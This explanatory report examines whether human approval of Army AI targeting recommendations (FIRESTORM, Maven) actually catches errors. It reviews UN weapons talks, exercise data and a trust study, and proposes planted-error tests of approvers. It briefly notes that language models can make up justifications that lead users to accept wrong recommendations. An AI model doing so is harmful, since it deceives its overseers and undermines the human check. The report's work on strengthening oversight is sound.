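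In the United Nations transcript of the September session, a speaker who was apparently the chair said the definition also depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. That could matter for the Army, because Coffman said in 2020 that the technology to take the human out already existed. If a commander could switch off the approval point and send recommendations straight to a weapon, a literal reader might count the system as autonomous even while people were still approving every shot.

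The 40-kilometer engagement probably falls outside this reading, because soldiers crewed the howitzer and it could not fire without them. A future gun that loads and fires itself would be harder to exclude.

Reactions to the text were mixed. Before the session, the ICRC (2026) had defended the draft's definition as workable and urged governments not to weaken it. Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not reflect all the progress governments had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The South Korean magazine 한겨레21 reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that the text had lost wording on human control and protection after three years of talks.

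Early in the treaty's review conference in November, a clear majority of states backed a plan to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The conference works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and by the early hours of 21 November the delegates had settled instead on a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Løvold, who favors new law, blames the United States as well as Russia for weakening the text.

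Even a binding treaty built on paragraph 25 might not have covered an operator approving FIRESTORM's recommendations. Other proposals would cover such approvals. An amendment that Representative Valerie Foushee offered in June, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would order a review of the risks of AI "selecting, recommending, or engaging targets without meaningful human control" or appropriate human judgment. The UN General Assembly also opened a separate discussion of military AI other than autonomous weapons in December 2024, with a resolution that asked governments for their views but put no new duties on them.

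## Has approval been tested as a safeguard, and how could it be?

The Army has not published any test of whether its approvers catch the software's mistakes. There are no public figures for Yuma or the later exercises on how many recommendations approvers rejected, how many wrong targets they approved, or how many seconds they took to decide. Classified figures may exist. Colonel Toby Magsig, who ran the 2021 exercise, said at CSIS that the Army had passed its findings to commanders at the secret and top secret levels. The Army's public results are mostly about equipment.

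### What the Army measured

Several shots went wrong during a demonstration for visitors at Yuma on 23 September 2020. Roque (2020), who covered it for Janes, reported "multiple misfires" and growing tension as people began to ask whether the network was to blame. Roque also found the rapid events hard to follow at times. Even a full count of the misfires would be little help in judging the approvers, because a gun can fail after someone approves a correct target, or work properly after someone approves a friendly truck by mistake.

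Officials also said that day that the software that recognized targets for air defense was "brittle", AFCEA reported, presumably meaning that it worked in familiar conditions and failed in others. So it probably made wrong identifications at Yuma that somebody could have caught. The officials did not give an error rate, and it is unclear whether operators noticed the errors during the runs or engineers found them later in the data.

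FIRESTORM's recommendations had no score either, as Patel acknowledged in 2021. He told AFCEA that the team planned to feed the program large amounts of targeting data in simulations and rate its choices with a "cost metric", meaning how close they came to the best possible choice. This would test the program, but Patel did not mention including an operator, and without one the simulations could not show whether a person notices a bad choice. The results do not seem to be public.

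The Army collected far more data in 2021. Gary Lambert, who led the analysis, said at CSIS that more than 300 observers and analysts took part. A board that included 19 three-star officers spent about six months agreeing on five questions. Lambert's team used these to decide what to measure, who would measure it, and whether to use system logs or observers. The observers' data cards and the instrument readings went into a repository so that analysts could use them to study new questions later.

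The five questions covered which new technologies help the services fight together, which ones help break through an enemy's defenses, how AI and robots speed up decisions and movement, how much network capacity all this needs, and how the equipment performs under enemy jamming. None covered whether people caught the software's errors. Lambert said the questions "drove everything", so probably nobody set out to count refusals. The logs may still contain them if the software recorded each click, and searching the repository would be an easy place to start.

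There were errors to find in 2021. Lambert said soldiers in the field rewrote the robots' recognition software after asking why it had misclassified a target. Magsig said graphics passed between the services' maps came out flipped, so a green box on the Navy's map became a red one on the Army's. The services also had no shared message for reporting that a target had been destroyed, so software could keep recommending shots at it.

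Approvers may not always have had the evidence to spot such mistakes. On some days, position reports from vehicles and soldiers used 96 percent of the network's capacity. Magsig wanted to keep capacity free for the pictures commanders need to make a decision, and expected that in a future war small amounts of data would have to provide "that level of comfort, that level of trust". A picture can make a commander comfortable without being good enough to expose a mistake, and the Army has published nothing on how often its pictures reassure commanders or expose mistakes.

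Probasco describes the Scarlet Dragon exercises as operational tests during Maven's development, but their best-known results concern speed and staff numbers. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, against 84 percent for the corps's human analysts. Those figures are for the software and the analysts working separately. To judge whether approval works as a safeguard, the Army would need to know how accurately analysts identify objects after seeing the software's answer.

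The Pentagon has an independent office for testing weapons in realistic conditions, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no chapter on Maven or FIRESTORM, although it has one on the Command Post Computing Environment, an older Army system whose tasks Maven now partly automates. The office may still be overseeing Maven, since it oversees 173 systems and doesn't write a chapter on each. But Directive 3000.09 doesn't require Maven to be tested, because it covers only weapons. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that recommendation software has escaped much scrutiny because people presume it preserves the human role. If they are right, officials have treated the presence of a human approver as a reason not to test the system that includes the approver.

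### The Armaments Center's trust study

The Army has studied whether soldiers trust AI. In 2023, the Pentagon set up a center to measure "calibrated" trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable a system is. Part of the work went to the Army's Armaments Center at Picatinny Arsenal, where engineers had developed FIRESTORM. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that the Armaments Center's behavioral researchers collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events.

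| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top wargame | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with those expected by 2030 and by 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four drone systems and watched live drops |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Mock battles | 18 | Gave feedback on new systems over three weeks; 11 of them trained on and deployed an armed drone |
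| Engineering event | 23 | Used the four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from drones; 6 trained with the armed robot |

In the live-fire event, the researchers split the drone operators into three groups whose drones succeeded at different rates, a promising way to test whether trust follows performance. But all three drones broke and the exercise stopped. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers managed to adjust its sights and finish a round of practice.

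Mezzacappa and colleagues also had trouble with their questionnaire. They used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. If a questionnaire measures trust, answers to its positive questions about trust should mostly move in the same direction. The analysis found four groups. Three made sense, covering whether the device follows the plan and works, whether it is dangerous, and how it compares with a human soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust whose answers ran against the rest of the model. The researchers concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust, and partly blamed confusing questions. The analysis drew on three events with 67 soldiers, a small sample for this method.

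Even a perfect questionnaire would not have shown whether approval works, because these soldiers operated drones and robots and the study did not have them accept or reject a weapon that software had paired with a target. Trust was also a poor predictor of whether people caught errors in the West Point experiment. The virtual environment came closest to what is needed, because the researchers used it to measure soldiers' performance and how much they relied on the equipment, but the data were still being analyzed when the study was published.

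The same laboratory has asked soldiers how sure an AI would have to be before they acted on its report. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) lists one such survey of 22 soldiers, covering human, robot and vehicle targets at different stages of a strike, and a pilot with 10 soldiers that compared stricter and looser rules for opening fire. Soldiers in related surveys wanted a kill switch, and control over lethality that wasn't a burden to use. Research on override functions, the listed topic closest to an approver's refusal, was still at the planning stage in March 2025.

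DOT&E notes that surveys are often the only way to find out about operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. But testers can count missed errors without a survey if they plant the errors themselves.

### A test that would answer the question

SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), from a university research center that works for the Defense Department, recommends that testers of AI try to disprove safety assumptions. The assumption here is that a person will stop a bad strike. Testers could try to disprove it by planting wrong recommendations among good ones and counting how many are approved. Airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice.

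The planted errors should resemble ones that have happened or easily could. Software might label a friendly truck as a launcher, or rely on a record that is years out of date, as in the Minab strike. It might recommend a target that has already been destroyed, or a howitzer when an occupied house is nearby and a more accurate weapon is available. In some trials it should fail to flag a launcher plainly visible in the image, because approvers can also fail by assuming that the software has found everything. Testers would have to score each kind of error separately, since a person who always spots friendly trucks may still miss a school.

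The approvers should be ordinary fire support staff, working on the screens they would use in war. Testers would vary the number of targets waiting and the time available, perhaps from a few seconds to a few minutes. For every recommendation, the software would log what the approver opened, how long they took, what they decided and why. The test can run in a simulator or with unloaded guns.

Some errors will be impossible for approvers to catch from the screen. To identify them, testers could give the same screens to experts with no time limit. If the experts can't find an error either, the Army needs to change the display, and more training for approvers won't help.

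Testers must also count the good recommendations that approvers refuse, because otherwise someone who refuses everything would get the best score. Excessive refusal is a realistic worry. A study whose abstract Schneier (2026) posted in *AI for Military Support* found strong aversion to algorithms' advice in military decisions, especially when collateral damage was high. To judge whether an approver is too trusting or too suspicious, a commander needs to know how often they approve bad recommendations and how often they refuse good ones.

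Unaided staff should get the same sensor data and amount of time. This comparison would quantify the defenders' claim that people also make terrible mistakes without the software. Testers should also work out what would have happened if nobody had checked the software, because approval's contribution is the difference between that result and the approvers' result.

### How many planted errors are enough?

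Suppose the approvers face 60 planted errors and stop every one. They might still miss some in future. If their true miss rate were 5 percent, they would get through 60 errors without a miss about one time in 20, because 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times is about 0.05. So the testers could say, with 95 percent confidence, that the miss rate is below about 5 percent. With no misses in *n* errors, the upper limit is

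limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

Approvers would have to catch about 300 errors without a miss to bring the upper limit on their miss rate down to 1 percent. If they miss a few, the limit rises quickly.

| Errors missed | Upper limit with 60 planted errors | Upper limit with 300 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 2.6% |

These limits assume the errors are independent, which they won't be if one person reviews them all. An approver who doesn't know what a certain vehicle looks like will miss it every time. Giving 20 approvers 15 errors each would therefore test the Army's practice better than giving one approver 300.

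Comparing two conditions requires more planted errors than testing one. If approvers miss 10 percent of errors when they have a minute and 20 percent when they have ten seconds, testers would need about 200 planted errors in each condition to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

The errors also have to be rare. If half of the recommendations were wrong, as in the West Point experiment, approvers would soon learn to distrust the software and would do better in the test than in war. At the 98.8 percent accuracy that Murray claimed for target recognition, a test with 60 errors would need 5,000 recommendations, and one with 300 errors would need 25,000.

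At 15 seconds each, 5,000 recommendations would take one person about 21 hours to review, or a cell of 20 people roughly an hour each. The longer test would take each of them just over five hours. Testing several kinds of error at several speeds would raise the total to perhaps a few weeks of work for one cell. The Army had more than 300 people collecting data in the desert in 2021, so it could staff such a test.

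### Asking people to check when the software is unsure

One way to improve approval is to focus people's attention on the targets most likely to be wrong. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, written at the US Army War College, propose a program that decides how much human checking each target gets, based on the recognition software's confidence and the commander's accepted level of risk. The commander would set that level with something like a dial.

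If the software's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk are both low, a person must verify every stage, from detecting the target to choosing the weapon. If both are high, software does everything except make the final decision to fire, which an officer always makes. In between, a person steps in when a score falls below a strict threshold. The program uses fuzzy logic, which avoids sharp cutoffs by letting a score belong partly to two categories. For example, a confidence of 66 out of 100 might count as half "moderate" and half "high".

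The design is meant to prevent a queue when satellites produce thousands of possible targets in a short time. Reserving the analysts for doubtful cases is sensible, and much better than rushing them through every target.

The drawback is that software can be confidently wrong. Lowrance and colleagues, for example, expect mistakes from a program that learned from summer pictures of exposed vehicles and then has to judge partly hidden ones in winter. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that a targeting algorithm in unfamiliar surroundings can produce wrong answers with full confidence, and those answers would skip the extra check.

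Lowrance and colleagues accept some of this risk because an officer still makes the final decision, which they describe as a failsafe. But nobody has publicly tested that decision. If the officer assumes the earlier stages were sound, and the program relaxed those stages because an officer would make the final decision, a wrong target could be approved without anyone having checked it properly.

They also suggest that a later version could learn how much checking to ask for, from rewards and penalties based on whether a human had to correct its decisions. This would work only with attentive humans, because if officers approved everything, the program would learn that light checking was enough.

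The paper proposed the design before it had been tested and listed experiments as future work. Planted errors would be a good way to test it, especially errors to which the software gives a high confidence score. Another good idea in the paper needs less technology. Analysts would spot-check sensor images without cues from the AI, to find targets it missed.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Such spot checks would also help with wrong labels, because the analyst would judge the picture before seeing the software's answer, as the West Point cadets did.

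Working in this order takes longer, because the analyst has to search the image instead of confirming a box around a vehicle. Doing this for every target would give up much of the software's advantage, but a cell could do it for a random tenth of them. At 1,000 targets an hour, that is 100 images, which would take one analyst 50 minutes at 30 seconds each. The commander would get a continuous estimate of how often the software and the analysts disagree in the place where they are fighting, which no test at home can provide.

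Explanations are an easier option. The study that Schneier posted found that "explainable AI" features, which show users the reasons behind a recommendation, made people less averse to the software's advice and encouraged them to evaluate it more thoughtfully. But more acceptance is only an improvement if the advice is right. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, warns that large language models can make up justifications and lead users to accept wrong recommendations. An explanation that points to evidence, such as the part of the image that looks like a launch tube, gives the approver something to check, which a fluent paragraph may not.

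### A minimum time

Americans for Responsible Innovation bases its proposed five-second minimum on research into how quickly people understand a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. According to the group, people understand almost nothing in under three seconds, and their understanding improves until about seven. These times are for seeing where other cars are, and the group says that time alone isn't enough.

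A test that varied how long approvers had to decide could give a better number than this borrowed one. If approvers missed 30 percent of planted errors at five seconds, 10 percent at 20 seconds and 9 percent at a minute, then 20 seconds would be a sensible minimum for that task. That minimum would lengthen queues unless the cell added a second approver.

### Qualifying the operators

CSET's advice is mainly about the people and units that use the software. CSET recommends that commanders decide in advance when and where their staff may use it, that operators involved in lethal operations pass an exam to earn a formal qualification, and that units be certified regularly. An officer in each unit would be responsible for AI safety and would record the software's flaws and users' mistakes, much as the services already report accidents.

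The Army's plans in early 2026 were more modest. According to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (U.S. Army), instructors were developing a standard eight-hour, hands-on course for Maven operators. Mike Clowser, who led the training plan, said the Army was fielding Maven so fast that it had to deliver training as quickly as possible. A week of instruction for the future trainers ended on 27 February, the day before the war against Iran began. Many operators had presumably learned Maven in their units by then, but not through this course.

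An exam with planted errors would fit into CSET's scheme, but it would have to work differently for a person than for a unit. At a realistic error rate, one operator would see only three errors in an hour of approving targets, too few to distinguish a careful operator from a lucky one. An individual exam would need many more errors per hour, which would make operators more alert than usual. Such an exam could show that operators can recognize a wrong recommendation. To learn whether they still notice a wrong one after hundreds of correct ones, the Army would have to hide a few errors in a unit's ordinary exercises and combine the results over several months.
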